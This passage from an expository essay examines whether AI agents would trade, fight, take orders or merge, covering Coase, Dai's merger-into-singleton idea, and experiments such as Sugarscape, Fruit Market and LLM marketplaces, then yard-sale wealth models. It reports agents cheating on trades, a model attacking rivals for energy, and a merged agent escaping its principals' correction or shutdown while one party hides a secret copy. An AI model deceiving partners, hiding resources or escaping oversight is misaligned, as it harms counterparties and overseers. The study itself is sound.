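Both outcomes are Pareto efficient and end in a trade that both agents accept. But the weaker agent would have been much better off if the stronger one had never been there, so this isn't voluntary exchange under the test suggested by Forethought's example of Alice and Bob. A record that began after the seizure would show only an ordinary trade between agents with unequal endowments.

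### Why agents might agree to take orders

Agents may also agree to take orders because it leaves them with less to negotiate. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production. Inside a firm, employees change departments because a manager tells them to, not because another department offers a higher price. Coase answered that using the market takes work, since buyers and sellers have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employment contract replaces many of those contracts with one, under which the worker follows instructions within agreed limits.

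Giving orders is most useful when the buyer doesn't yet know what it will need. The film agent may have to see the first frames before it can tell whether it needs colour correction, sound editing or a second render. It could negotiate for each job as it arises, or hire a helper for the night and assign jobs as it goes along. This kind of command differs from force because the helper can refuse the contract or return to the market.

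Coase also explained why one firm doesn't take over the whole economy. As a firm grows, extra work costs more to organise and its managers make more mistakes in using resources. The firm tends to expand until organising one more transaction costs as much as buying the same thing on the market or having another firm organise it.

Suppose negotiating any task on the market costs $3. An agent that gives orders spends $1 on supervising the first task, $2 on the second, $3 on the third, and so on. It will supervise about three tasks itself and buy the rest. If AI cuts the cost of negotiating to $1, the agent will supervise only one. If AI instead makes supervision ten times cheaper and negotiating still costs $3, the agent will supervise about thirty.

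Krier expects AI to make bargaining much easier, but AI may make supervision easier too, so it's unclear whether markets will replace firms. Rules can also favor one over the other. Coase points out that a sales tax applies to market transactions but not to the same transactions inside a firm, which encourages firms to grow.

Some experimental evidence suggests that language-model agents follow one another's plans without being forced to. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a village of 18 agents over 30 rounds. Twelve belonged to one of two clans, and six had no family ties. In each round, the agents discussed and proposed who should do which work, then each chose its own. No agent could enforce a proposal.

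Ji and colleagues measured an agent's authority by how often others adopted its proposals. Agents that made more proposals had more authority, while past payoffs and the amount of communication had no robust separate effect. This may be partly because an agent that proposes more often has more chances to be followed. The experiment also doesn't show that agents prefer giving orders to trading, because the researchers pooled each community's output and divided it by a fixed rule.

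### Why agents might merge

An agent taking orders needs more supervision when its values differ from those of the agent giving them, since it may neglect the work or pursue its own aims. In *trade or merge?*, a mailing-list post, Dai (2008) argues that AI systems could avoid this problem in a way that companies can't.

Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, but they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and hidden information prevents some deals. They can also merge, but then they have to keep managing people whose interests differ from the company's. Two AI systems could build a third that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, and give it everything they own. The new system would have no separate interests to manage. Dai suggests that any society of AIs might therefore merge voluntarily into a singleton, a single agent in control of everything.

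The merger would still require a bargain over the weights. Suppose A wants proteins modelled, B wants films rendered, and their successor has 100 hours to use. If each hour spent on a goal is worth 1 to the agent that holds it, a weight of 51% for A and 49% for B makes the successor spend all 100 hours on proteins. Diminishing returns make the division less extreme. If each agent's utility is the square root of the hours spent on its goal, the weights lead to these divisions:

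| Weight on A's goal | Weight on B's goal | Hours for A | Hours for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 60% | 40% | 69 | 31 |
| 67% | 33% | 80 | 20 |

The choice of weights therefore decides who gets what, as prices and endowments do in a market. Equal weights aren't automatically fair, because utilities have no common unit. If A doubles all its utility numbers, equal weights give it 80 hours instead of 50. Each agent can also gain by misreporting its values before the merger, as buyers and sellers can in a market. Neither agent will accept weights that leave it worse off than it would be if it traded or fought, so a stronger agent can demand a larger weight.

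If the agents also disagree about the future, each may want its goal to count for more when its own predictions come true. A successor built on those terms would gradually favour the goal of the agent with the better forecasts.

Merging replaces many small bargains with one very large one, and the agents have to trust the result. Dai argues that they need only check the successor AI while they build it, which seems easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. They could build it somewhere both can watch, transfer their resources in stages and then shut themselves down. But inspecting the successor wouldn't reveal whether one of the original agents had kept a secret copy of itself or a hidden store of resources.

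It would also be hard to extract the values to be merged. A neural network doesn't usually contain a line of code that defines its utility function, and the parts that rank outcomes may be hard to separate from the rest. The agents' principals could also object, because a user who can correct or shut down an agent would lose that control if the agent merged with one that accepts no correction.

Better verification would make trade easier as well as merger, so it doesn't necessarily favour merger. If two agents can prove that a new AI will pursue their combined goals, they can probably also build one that only holds deposits and enforces a contract. That would remove many of the problems with trade that make merger attractive, and each agent would keep its own goals and most of its property. Merger would still have an advantage when the agents expect too many future decisions to cover in a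 contract.

Dai also considers minds that can't merge but can modify themselves. They could all adopt a common utility function if a trusted third party checked that everyone had done so. The process may stop when only two groups are left, because no third party would remain to check them. Those two groups would still have to trade, fight or agree on a division.

### Experiments on rank and competition for options

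Learning agents can settle into a hierarchy without anyone assigning ranks. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained populations of agents on Chicken, a two-player game in which each player either acts aggressively (a hawk) or yields (a dove). A hawk does best against a dove, but two hawks do worse than if either had yielded. In each episode, the researchers paired the agents at random and let each agent see only its opponent's identity.

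All 300 runs produced a dominance hierarchy, in which some agents were consistently more aggressive and others yielded to them. Most populations developed different hierarchies, so which agents dominated depended on how they had learned to treat each other. Some hierarchies ranked the agents in a single order from top to bottom, while others contained loops in which A dominated B, B dominated C and C dominated A. When the researchers moved some of the trained agents into a group of untrained ones, the untrained agents learned the same hierarchy.

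A stable ranking lets agents avoid damaging clashes without negotiating, much as the known order of strength does in the jungle. But here the agents created the ranking themselves. They had no goods to exchange in the game and no way to make an offer, so the result doesn't show that they would choose hierarchy over trade.

Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, ran earlier experiments on competition for options. Two agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI, moved around a three-by-three grid. Harris used a measure called POWER, which estimates how useful a position is for achieving many possible goals, not just the agent's current one.

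When the two agents' goals were independent, their interests in gaining power tended to conflict. So agents can have reason to compete for useful positions even if neither cares whether the other succeeds. Harris regards the setting as a model of the limiting case, not of the transition towards it. The agents also had no property rights or contracts, so the result shows a reason for conflict but not whether a deal could have removed it.

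### Which conditions favour which outcome

Agents are most likely to trade when they would lose a lot by fighting, know roughly how strong the others are and can rely on agreements. It also helps if the goods are divisible and the agents know in advance what they need, as buyers of standard processor-hours do.

Agents are more likely to fight when attacking first brings a large advantage, when their relative strength is about to change quickly, or when they can't prove what they are capable of. If some agents are much stronger than others and everyone can see it, the weaker ones are more likely to submit than fight, either by handing over what they have or by trading on terms that reflect the threat.

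Giving orders suits work that is hard to specify in advance, as long as supervision takes little effort and the agents can accept a common plan. The agents don't need to share values, but giving orders is harder when they don't. Merging is the most demanding option because the agents must be able to state their values, agree on how to weight them, inspect the successor and prove that they have kept nothing back. Their owners and the law must also allow it.

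Most agents today work for a person or company under laws that protect property and enforce contracts. Those conditions favour trade between owners and giving orders within each owner's group of agents. That could change if agents gained resources that no court could reach, or if one group's capabilities grew too fast for the others to respond.

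## Does exchange appear in experiments when nobody tells the agents to trade?

Artificial agents often trade when someone has built them a way to do it. In some experiments, the rules make agents trade whenever both would gain. In others, agents can make offers but have to learn or decide to do so. There is very little evidence that agents invent trade themselves in the most demanding test, where they have only basic actions, such as dropping an item on the ground.

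### Trade built into the rules

The best-known early experiment is Sugarscape, which Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell described in their 1996 book *Growing Artificial Societies*. In this simulation, simple agents on a grid gather sugar, eat some each turn and die if they run out. Agents differ in how far they can see and how quickly they use up food. When Epstein and Axtell added a second food, spice, and let neighbours trade, a market formed.

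When two neighbours met, the program applied a trading rule, so the agents didn't decide to trade. The program worked out how much spice each would give up for a unit of sugar, then set the price at the geometric mean of the two valuations (the square root of their product). The agents swapped at that price if both gained, and repeated the process until they had nothing left to gain. Mesa's *Sugarscape Constant Growback Model with Traders* reproduces this rule in modern code.

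Suppose Agent A uses 2 units of sugar and 1 of spice each turn, and holds 10 sugar and 20 spice. Its sugar will last 5 turns and its spice 20, so it values a unit of sugar at 20/5 = 4 units of spice. Agent B uses 1 sugar and 2 spice each turn, and holds 20 sugar and 40 spice. Its sugar and spice will both last 20 turns, so it values a unit of sugar at 1 unit of spice. The price is √(4 × 1) = 2, so A pays B 2 units of spice for 1 of sugar. After the trade, A values sugar a little less and B values it a little more, and the next unit sells for about 1.9 units of spice.

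When the agents lived forever and had fixed tastes, the average price settled close to the competitive equilibrium, even though nobody announced a price and each agent dealt only with its neighbours. But the agents traded less than they would have in equilibrium, so they missed some of the possible gains from trade. When Epstein and Axtell gave the agents limited lives and changing tastes, the average price kept changing instead of settling.

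Trade let more agents survive, but it also made wealth more unequal. Wealth was already very uneven when sugar was the only food and nobody traded, partly because agents that saw further and ate less could save more. With trade, even agents that started with the same holdings and tastes could end up with different levels of welfare because they met different partners and traded at different prices, which couldn't happen in a market with one price for everyone.

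Some of the extra inequality may arise because trade keeps more agents alive. If two agents hold 10 units each and a third starves, the Gini coefficient among the living is 0. If trade keeps the third agent alive with 1 unit, the coefficient is 0.29, although nobody is poorer.

The effect on survival may also be smaller than the book suggests. Epstein and Axtell reported that trade and lending raised the number of agents the grid could support by 10% to 25%. Kremer-Herman and Gupta (2023), in *Replacing Sugarscape*, rebuilt the simulation and found an average increase of about 3% and a maximum of 5%, with slight decreases in a few runs. They couldn't determine why their results differed, because the book leaves out many of the original settings. The result about prices is better supported, because the agents' valuations of sugar and spice stabilised over time in the rebuilt simulation.

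### Trade as an action that agents can learn

Sugarscape shows how a price can form without an auctioneer, but its agents had no choice about trading. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Johanson, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind let their agents choose whether to trade. They trained 16 agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. At the start, the agents didn't know what their actions did or that the other agents had goals.

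The agents played in a simulated world called Fruit Market, which has apple trees, banana trees and two kinds of farmer. An Apple Farmer standing on a ripe apple tree picks two apples at once, but on a banana tree it has only a 5% chance per turn of picking any fruit. It gets 1 point for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. Banana Farmers have the opposite skills and tastes. An agent loses a quarter of a point for every step, and one that hasn't eaten for 30 turns loses a point per turn until it eats.

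To trade, an agent chooses from 18 offers, such as "give 2 apples for 1 banana". If two agents within four tiles of each other have compatible offers, the program swaps their fruit automatically, so neither can take the other's fruit without giving what it offered.

The agents quickly learned to trade. Apple Farmers came to grow mostly apples and eat mostly bananas, while Banana Farmers did the reverse. The agents settled on swapping 3 apples for 3 bananas when the two kinds of tree were equally common, and 3 apples for 2 bananas when apple trees were twice as common.

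The rewards didn't force the agents to choose those prices. Even at the worst rate available, an Apple Farmer could still gain by swapping 3 apples, worth 3 points to it, for a banana worth 8. But the trading system encouraged competition by giving priority to the most generous offer nearby, so an agent that undercut its rivals made more sales.

Apple prices rose when there were fewer apple trees or more banana trees, as a textbook would predict. But when Johanson and colleagues made apples up to five times as rewarding for Banana Farmers, the farmers didn't offer more for them.

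Some agents also learned to profit from differences in price. In one version, walls divided the world into a region rich in apples, a region rich in bananas and a region between them. Agents couldn't cross the walls but could trade over them. When the middle region had plenty of trees, the agents there sold what they grew. After the researchers removed three quarters of those trees, four of the eight agents assigned to the middle region became merchants.

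A merchant could buy 6 apples for 2 bananas on one side and sell them for 9 bananas on the other. Merchants bought about half of the fruit they sold. Merchants with the Apple Farmer role earned 22% more than the other Apple Farmers in the middle region, and those with the Banana Farmer role earned 32% more than the other Banana Farmers there.

Trade made some agents better off than others, but it didn't concentrate wealth in a few hands. On the map without regions, agents with the same role earned almost the same amount. This may be partly because each episode lasted 1,000 turns and the next one started afresh, so no agent could build up a fortune over many episodes.

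Trade also made some agents worse off. When the walls were too thick to trade across, a Banana Farmer in the apple region could charge 3 apples for each banana. Thinner walls let in competitors from the middle region. Agents earned more as a group, but those that had been growing the locally scarce fruit earned much less.

### What the agents needed before they would trade

The results of Fruit Market depended on many choices the researchers made to encourage trade. They gave the agents fixed roles because, in their experience, learning agents find it much easier to produce everything they want for themselves than to grow a surplus of one thing and swap it. The agents provided for themselves before they learned to trade. Self-sufficiency is an alternative to trade that's easy to overlook when comparing trade with fighting, giving orders or merging.

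Johanson and colleagues also changed or removed parts of the world to see what trade depended on:

- **Hunger:** The penalty for not eating played a critical role in whether trade emerged, although trained agents almost never went hungry. One likely reason is that it gave Apple Farmers a use for apples before anyone traded. Without it, they could wait at banana trees for the fruit they preferred, and would have few apples to offer.
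- **The cost of moving:** When each step cost a full point instead of a quarter, the agents hardly traded. The few exchanges took place at about one for one, however common each fruit was. But if the researchers added a trading post that always offered to swap at a fixed rate, the agents learned to trade despite the higher cost.
- **The learning method:** Agents built on a design only a few years older earned close to the worst possible score.

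Even the reward for eating can hinder trade. Once an agent learns that eating fruit brings a reward, it eats whatever it has and is left with nothing to trade. Coins don't cause this problem because an agent can only keep or spend them.

Some trials replaced the offer system with simpler actions, such as dropping fruit or giving it to a neighbour. These are enough for trade in principle, since one agent can drop an apple, wait for another to drop a banana, and pick up the banana while the other takes the apple. But the agents didn't learn to trade rationally this way.

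This is hard to learn by trial and error. If a swap takes four correct moves in a row, and an agent acting at random makes each one with a probability of 1 in 20, the whole sequence succeeds on average once in 160,000 attempts. Until then, an agent that drops an apple usually loses it, so it learns to stop dropping them. The offer system reduces the swap to two compatible offers and removes the risk of theft.

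So the agents in Fruit Market learned that trading was worthwhile and found reasonable prices, but they didn't invent trade. Agents with a better learning method might invent it, since these were state of the art only for 2022.

### Language models already know what trade is

Language-model agents don't have to discover trade by chance, because they have learned about it from human writing. But they don't necessarily trade well. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), Struski, Swistak and colleagues repeated classic economic experiments with language models in place of people. The agents took part in double auctions, where both buyers and sellers name prices. Their markets approached equilibrium more slowly than human markets, or not at all, and so allocated goods less efficiently.

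Agents may also cheat. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, built a marketplace of 18 agents, all running the model DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could make one of three goods. It lost 1 point for each unit it made and gained 3 points for each unit of the other two goods it consumed. Ng and Shen told each agent that it was a self-interested trader with no obligation to cooperate. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and send nothing back.

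Ng and Shen ran the market for 200 rounds under eight conditions. The agents could talk to each other in all eight, and seven added a further rule. After round 50, the researchers gradually brought in 16 "trolls", programs that always cheat. The table gives the average honest agent's total utility over all rounds.

| Rule added | What it does | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out trades that agents hand over to it | 1,556 |
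| Network rewiring | Agents can drop trading partners and ask for new ones | 1,352 |
| Governance | An automated regulator warns, fines and suspends agents | 1,288 |
| None | Agents can only talk | 1,209 |
| Contracting | Agents can sign contracts with a penalty for breaking them | 1,130 |
| Global reputation | Everyone sees a trust score for each agent | 1,105 |
| Judicial | Victims can pay to file a complaint | 852 |
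| Costly sanctions | Agents can pay to punish others | 685 |

Ng and Shen's data show no collapse in the gains from trade, although they write that self-interested agents without constraints tend to cheat and that this makes the gains collapse. With no added rule, the agents made 12,563 trades. Each agent earned an average of 6.4 points per round before the trolls arrived, and honest agents still earned 5.7 with all 16 trolls in the market. An agent that couldn't trade would have earned nothing at best.

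One reason may be that these agents gained little by cheating. An agent that cheats when swapping its own good for one it needs only keeps a unit that it can't consume and could replace for 1 point, whereas an honest agent profits by 2 points and can probably repeat the trade. Each agent also had only seven to nine trading partners and saw a record of how often each had cheated, so a cheat could soon run out of willing partners. Even the condition with no added rule therefore included a basic form of reputation.

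Mediation had the best result, 29% above talking alone. If both sides hand a trade to the mediator, neither can cheat. But four of the seven added rules did worse than no rule. With contracts, for example, the agents needed several steps to reach an agreement, and they broke about a fifth of the contracts that came due.

The exact ranking is uncertain because Ng and Shen ran each condition only once. They also tried to disrupt the mediated market with language-model agents acting as trolls. The most damaging attack, in which trolls cited real trades but made up suspicious motives for them, reduced honest agents' utility by 13%. A cruder attack increased it by 14%. Ng and Shen suggest that the cruder trolls gave the others more chances to trade, but a difference of this size could also be due to chance.

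In another experiment, most attempts at trade failed. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) put 100 language-model agents into a version of Sugarscape where an agent can agree to a trade and then break its promise. Half the agents use up sugar quickly and half use up spice quickly, so they depend on trade to survive.

Hsing and colleagues compared two populations of agents. One used unmodified Qwen3-14B, and the other used a copy trained to argue for cooperation in a different game. Every agent in both populations received instructions that made it selfish and distrustful.

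| | Unmodified model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters that ended in a completed trade | 21.6% | 91.5% |
| Deaths from old age instead of starvation | 13% | 85% |
| Average lifespan, in turns | 44.3 | 72.4 |
| Average wealth at death | 47.5 | 144.6 |

The unmodified agents knew what trade was and needed it to live, yet nearly four in five encounters ended without a trade. Agents had more to gain from cheating here than in Ng and Shen's market because each one needs both foods and can use the food it keeps by breaking a promise. They also move around and live for at most 100 turns, which may make a bad reputation less harmful. Because the agents were instructed to be exploitative, the result doesn't show how the same model would behave by default.

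The training used the Red-Black Game, in which two teams of five repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. Hsing and colleagues found that replacing one member of an unmodified team with a trained "seed" agent raised the team's rate of cooperation from 25% to 62%. The seed persuaded its teammates by argument, and when it could only announce its vote, the rate was 38%. In Sugarscape, the researchers replaced all 100 agents, so the trading results don't show whether a few cooperative agents could make trade work in a market where most agents cheat.

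Few experiments have given language-model agents a chance to invent trade. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, came fairly close to testing this. Their agents could send messages, share energy with their neighbours, or attack them and take their energy, but had no trade action. The agents often shared when energy was plentiful.

In a harsher test, the researchers placed two agents next to each other with little energy and no way to get more. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%. The two Claude models never attacked, and one of them shared in 83% of trials. When the researchers described the situation to GPT-4o as a game, its attack rate fell to 17%. These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each model had only a handful of trials. The models are also now outdated.

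The lack of trade in this world isn't surprising. Energy was the only good, so two agents could never each have something that the other valued more. At most, one could have lent energy to the other and been repaid later, but in the harsh test neither was likely to live long enough to repay a loan.

### Markets that designers impose

Developers sometimes make agents trade to coordinate their work. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses a market to organise agents working on the same problem. At each step, every agent checks whether its skills apply. Among those that qualify, the highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted just before it. When the environment gives a reward, the agent acting at that moment receives it.

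Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor bids 3 and a verifier bids 4, and they act in that order. The planner pays 2 to the system and receives 3 from the executor, for a profit of 1. The executor pays 3 and receives 4 from the verifier, also for a profit of 1. The verifier pays 4, so it makes a profit of 6 if its answer earns a reward of 10 and loses 4 if the answer is wrong. An agent can therefore profit without receiving a reward directly, as long as its work is useful to the agents that act after it.

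All agents also pay rent. The system deletes those that go bankrupt and makes slightly altered copies of those that get rich. It is designed to let agents accumulate wealth because it uses wealth to select which agents to keep.

On a set of mathematics problems, a population of limited agents improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in its best run, but the average across runs was 43.9%. A single agent built on the same model, without those limits, scored 51.9%. On questions about company finances, each agent in the market could use only one of the four tools, but the market improved from 45% to 60%, while the single agent scored 45%.

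The market rules seem to account for some of the improvement. Performance generally fell when the researchers removed parts of the design, such as the auction, according to *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article from the Harvard institute where some of them work. In the mathematics test, Qi and colleagues found that changing the rent or the size of the rewards lowered the average score to between 39% and 42%.

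*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) describes another market of this kind. On a research task, a market of small, cheap models achieved 82% of the accuracy gain from switching to a larger model, at about a tenth of the cost.

Economy of Minds doesn't show that agents with different values choose markets. The agents all run on the same model and work on the same task, so they would fail Lee and colleagues' test of independence. They also can't negotiate, because the system permanently sets each agent's bid when it creates the agent. A new agent's bid is always slightly higher than those of its first competitors, which guarantees it one chance to act. When training ends, the payments stop and the bids only decide who acts next.

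### How far agents are driven towards markets

If agents with different values were driven towards markets, they should choose trade even when they have other options. The experiments rarely gave them many:

| Experiment | Could agents provide for themselves? | Could they cheat or steal? |
|---|---|---|
| Sugarscape with trade | Yes, by gathering both foods | No |
| Fruit Market | Yes, but slowly | No |
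| 18-agent marketplace | No | Yes, by not delivering |
| Sugarscape with broken promises | Only with difficulty | Yes, by not delivering |

None of these experiments let agents choose between trading with a neighbour and openly attacking it, and none let them merge. Masumori and Ikegami allowed attacks but gave the agents nothing to trade. We therefore can't tell from these results how often agents would prefer trade to force.

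There is better support for the narrower claim that agents that want different things tend to trade if they have a ready-made way to swap goods, would struggle to provide for themselves, and can't gain much by cheating. These conditions aren't unusual. For example, an agent that buys computing time from a cloud provider can't make its own, and usually has a payment system and a legal contract for the purchase.

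Language-model agents probably need less help to trade than the agents in Fruit Market, because they can propose a swap in words. But they learned to do this from people, so their willingness to trade is poor evidence that any group of agents with different values would develop markets on their own. Fruit Market tested that idea more directly, and its agents traded only after the researchers had built the offer system.

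For now, agents are probably in markets mainly because people put them there. A developer may put agents in a market because it coordinates them well, as in Economy of Minds, or because they buy and sell for customers who already use markets.

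## Can fair deals between equals still leave one agent with everything?

When every agent trades at one common price, no agent leaves the market with more wealth than it brought. But agents that haggle in pairs often settle a little above or below that price, and each such error moves wealth from one agent to the other. Even if all the agents start equal, bargain equally well, and are as likely to gain as to lose from each error, one agent ends up with almost everything in the best-known model of such deals. Under other rules that look just as fair, wealth stays spread out.

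### Two rounds of the yard-sale model

Anirban Chakraborti proposed the model in 2002, and Brian Hayes named it after the haggling at yard sales. In each round, chance picks two agents, and a fair coin decides which of them gains from the deal. The amount at stake is a fraction β of what the poorer one owns. If the poorer agent has x and the richer has y, they end up with either

x + βx and y − βx, or x − βx and y + βx.

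*A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model* (Börgers and Greengard, 2023) describes the transfer as an error, such as an overpayment by an agent that lacks information. For example, if an agent pays 50 for a dataset worth 30, the seller gains 20.

Suppose two agents start with 100 each, and each deal moves a share β of the poorer agent's wealth, where β is 20%. The first deal moves 20, so the winner has 120 and the loser 80. The second deal moves only 16, because the poorer agent now has 80.

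| | First winner | First loser | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| After one deal | 120 | 80 | 0.10 |
| The first loser wins the second deal | 104 | 96 | 0.02 |
| The first winner wins again | 136 | 64 | 0.18 |

Each deal is fair, because an agent with 120 is equally likely to have 104 or 136 after the next one, an average of 120. But if each agent wins once, they don't return to 100 each, because the first loser had less to stake when it won. Averaged over all possible results, the Gini coefficient is 0.10 after one or two deals and about 0.14 after three.

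### Why the gap grows

A win multiplies the poorer agent's wealth by 1.2, and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. One win and one loss leave it with 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of what it had. If it meets only richer agents and wins exactly 50 of 100 deals, it keeps about 13% of its wealth.

On average, the agent still breaks even. Starting from 1, two deals can leave it with 1.44, 0.96, 0.96 or 0.64, which average 1. But three of those four results are below 1. As the deals continue, a few very lucky agents keep the average at 1 while most get poorer.

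The richer agent doesn't have this difficulty because it risks a smaller share of its wealth. When the two agents hold 136 and 64, the stake of 12.8 is 20% of the poorer agent's wealth but about 9% of the richer one's. The richer agent can therefore survive a longer run of losses, as Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues (2017) note in *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition*. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) compares the process to a random walk whose steps shrink as it nears zero, so an agent with very little wealth has trouble recovering.

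The effect on the Gini coefficient follows from how a deal changes the gap, d, between two agents' holdings. A fair deal is equally likely to widen or narrow the gap by some amount s, so the new gap is either d + s or |d − s|. These average to the larger of d and s, so the expected gap never shrinks, and it grows whenever the deal is big enough to reverse the two agents' order. At 120 to 80, the gap is 40 and the next deal changes it by 32, so the average stays at 40. At 104 to 96, the gap is 8 and the next deal changes it by 38.4, so the average rises to 38.4.

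The same holds for the gap between a trader and an agent that sits out the round. Because total wealth is fixed, the Gini coefficient is the sum of all these gaps divided by a constant, so its expected value can't fall. Boghosian, Johnson and Marcq (2014), in *An H theorem for Boltzmann's equation for the Yard-Sale Model*, proved that in a very large population the coefficient itself never falls and tends to 1. In a small group it can fall for a while, as it does from 0.10 to 0.02 in the example.

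Börgers and Greengard prove in half a page that a finite group also ends with one owner. They track the sum of the squares of the agents' shares of total wealth, which is 1/n when n agents are equal and 1 when one agent has everything. If a deal puts a share ω at stake, the expected change in the sum is

½[(x + ω)² + (y − ω)²] + ½[(x − ω)² + (y + ω)²] − x² − y² = 2ω².

The sum therefore rises on average with every deal, but it can never exceed 1, so the stakes must eventually shrink toward zero. In the example, the sum starts at 0.5 and the first deal raises it by 0.02. The total expected rise over all deals is only 25 times that. But as long as two agents both own a sizeable amount, they will keep meeting by chance and trading for sizeable stakes. The stakes can therefore shrink toward zero only if one agent ends up with all the wealth.

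Luck decides which agent ends with everything. Börgers and Greengard note that each agent's chance equals its starting share, so after the first deal the chances are 60% and 40%. Each agent's chance still equals its starting share if some agents are more cautious and stake a smaller fraction than others whenever they are the poorer party.

### A small edge for the richer party

Richer agents may also get better terms. *The Nonuniversality of Wealth Distribution Tails Near Wealth Condensation Criticality* (Polk and Boghosian, 2020) gives the example of mortgage rates, which differ substantially between rich and poor borrowers. Researchers call this wealth-attained advantage and model it by weighting the coin that decides who gains from each trade in favor of the richer agent.

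If the richer agent wins 55% of the time, an agent with 120 will have 121.6 on average after the next deal, instead of 120. In general, a winning chance of ½ + δ for the richer agent adds 4δω(y − x) to the expected rise in the sum of squares, so the proof of condensation still holds. But an agent's chance of ending with everything no longer has to equal its starting share.

Since a fair coin already leaves one owner, the edge matters most when something pulls the other way. In the fair version, any tax on wealth that is shared out equally, however small, prevents condensation. With an edge, the tax also has to be strong enough to offset it. Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and Wang (2016), in *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange*, study an edge that grows with the gap between the two agents. If ζ measures the edge and τ the rate of redistribution for the richest, one agent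 ends up with a share of

1 − τ/ζ

when ζ is larger than τ, and with no more than a negligible share otherwise. An edge twice as strong as the redistribution gives one agent half of everything, and an edge four times as strong gives it three quarters. Its share grows slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off.

The outcome also depends on how the richer party's edge varies with the wealth gap. In an earlier model by Cristian Moukarzel and colleagues, the richer party has the same edge however small the gap, and the outcome jumps at a threshold from no dominant agent to one that owns everything.

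### Rules that don't leave one owner

Suppose the loser of each deal pays the winner a fifth of its own wealth. If the agents start with 120 and 80, they end with either 136 and 64 or 96 and 104. At even odds, the richer agent averages 116, so wealth tends to flow back to the poorer agent and doesn't build up in one agent's hands.

Under this rule, however, the richer agent would refuse to trade. Hayes called the rule "theft and fraud" because an agent would have to be deceived into trading with a poorer one. Greenberg and Gao (2023), in *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling*, write that if agents could choose whether to trade, trading under this rule would stop as soon as their wealth differed. Under the yard-sale rule, neither agent has a reason to refuse, since neither expects to lose.

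In additive exchange, the stake doesn't depend on either party's wealth. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko (2000), in *Statistical mechanics of money*, simulated agents that start with equal amounts of money and meet in random pairs. In each meeting, one agent is picked to pay the other a small fixed sum, and no money moves if it can't pay. Holdings spread out until they settle into an exponential distribution, in which the number of agents falls steadily as wealth rises.

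This distribution is far from equal. With an average holding of 100, about 63% of agents have less than the average, and the richest tenth hold about a third of the money. Two agents picked at random differ by 100 on average, and dividing that by twice the average holding gives a Gini coefficient of 0.5. But the agents keep changing places, so one that is rich now may be poor later. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko also let agents borrow up to 800 when the average holding was 1,000. This made the distribution 1.8 times as wide, which by the same formula raises the Gini coefficient to 0.9.

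A small case shows why additive exchange never leaves one agent with everything permanently. Three agents can hold three coins in ten ways: one coin each, all three coins with any one agent, or a split of 2, 1 and 0 in any of six orders. Every one-coin payment can be undone by an equally likely payment in the other direction, so in the long run the group spends a tenth of its time in each arrangement. Some agent holds all three coins 30% of the time, but it always loses one eventually. In a large population, such a tiny share of the possible arrangements give one agent nearly everything that this almost never happens.

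Additive exchange avoids leaving one agent with everything only because agents with money keep making deals with broke ones on bad terms. If a broke agent wins, it receives a coin, and if it loses, it pays nothing. Its partner can lose a coin but can't gain one, and would refuse the deal if it had the choice. Greenberg and Gao describe an otherwise similar model, by Slava Ispolatov and colleagues, that removes agents once they reach zero. In that model, one agent eventually collects everything.

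### When shares settle without concentrating

Some cryptocurrencies use a proportional rule called proof of stake. To update the ledger, the protocol repeatedly picks an investor at random and pays it new coins. Each investor's chance of being picked equals its share of the coins. *Evolution of Shares in a Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrency* (Roşu and Saleh, 2020) shows that each investor's expected share stays constant, although critics argue that the rule makes the rich richer because large holders win more often.

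In their example, ten investors have one coin each and the reward is one coin. Each investor has a 10% chance of winning, which raises its share from 1/10 to 2/11, a gain of 9/110. It has a 90% chance of losing, which lowers its share to 1/11, a drop of 1/110. Its expected share therefore stays at exactly 1/10. A richer investor is more likely to win, but its share falls further when it loses.

Actual shares also settle, because each new coin is a smaller part of a growing total. When there are 10 coins, a one-coin reward adds a tenth to the supply, but when there are 1,000, it adds a thousandth. If an investor starts with a share π of N coins and each reward is one coin, its final share has a variance of π(1 − π)/(N + 1). An investor that starts with one of two coins is equally likely to end up with any share from 0 to 100%. If it starts with 1,000 of 2,000 coins, its final share typically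 differs from 50% by about one percentage point.

That stability disappears if rewards grow as fast as the supply. Suppose each reward is always 10% of the existing coins. An investor with half the coins then holds either 54.5% or 45.5% after the next reward, however long the system has been running. Tang (2022) proved in *Stability of shares in the Proof of Stake Protocol* that with geometrically growing rewards, one random investor eventually gets the entire supply, even though expected shares never change.

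Small investors face a risk even when rewards are constant. According to Tang's results, if the reward is one coin, an investor that starts with one coin among a very large number has about a 39% chance of ending with less than half its starting share and about a 14% chance of more than doubling it. An investor that starts with a tiny fraction of a coin will almost certainly lose nearly all of its share.

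A theorem by the mathematician Joseph Doob explains much of the difference between these rules. If an agent's expected share never changes and its actual share must stay between 0 and 100%, the actual share must settle in the long run, so changes in it must shrink toward zero. With a constant proof-of-stake reward, the changes shrink because the supply grows. In the yard-sale model, they shrink toward zero only when all but one of the agents have almost nothing to stake.

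| Rule | Is every deal fair to both sides? | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
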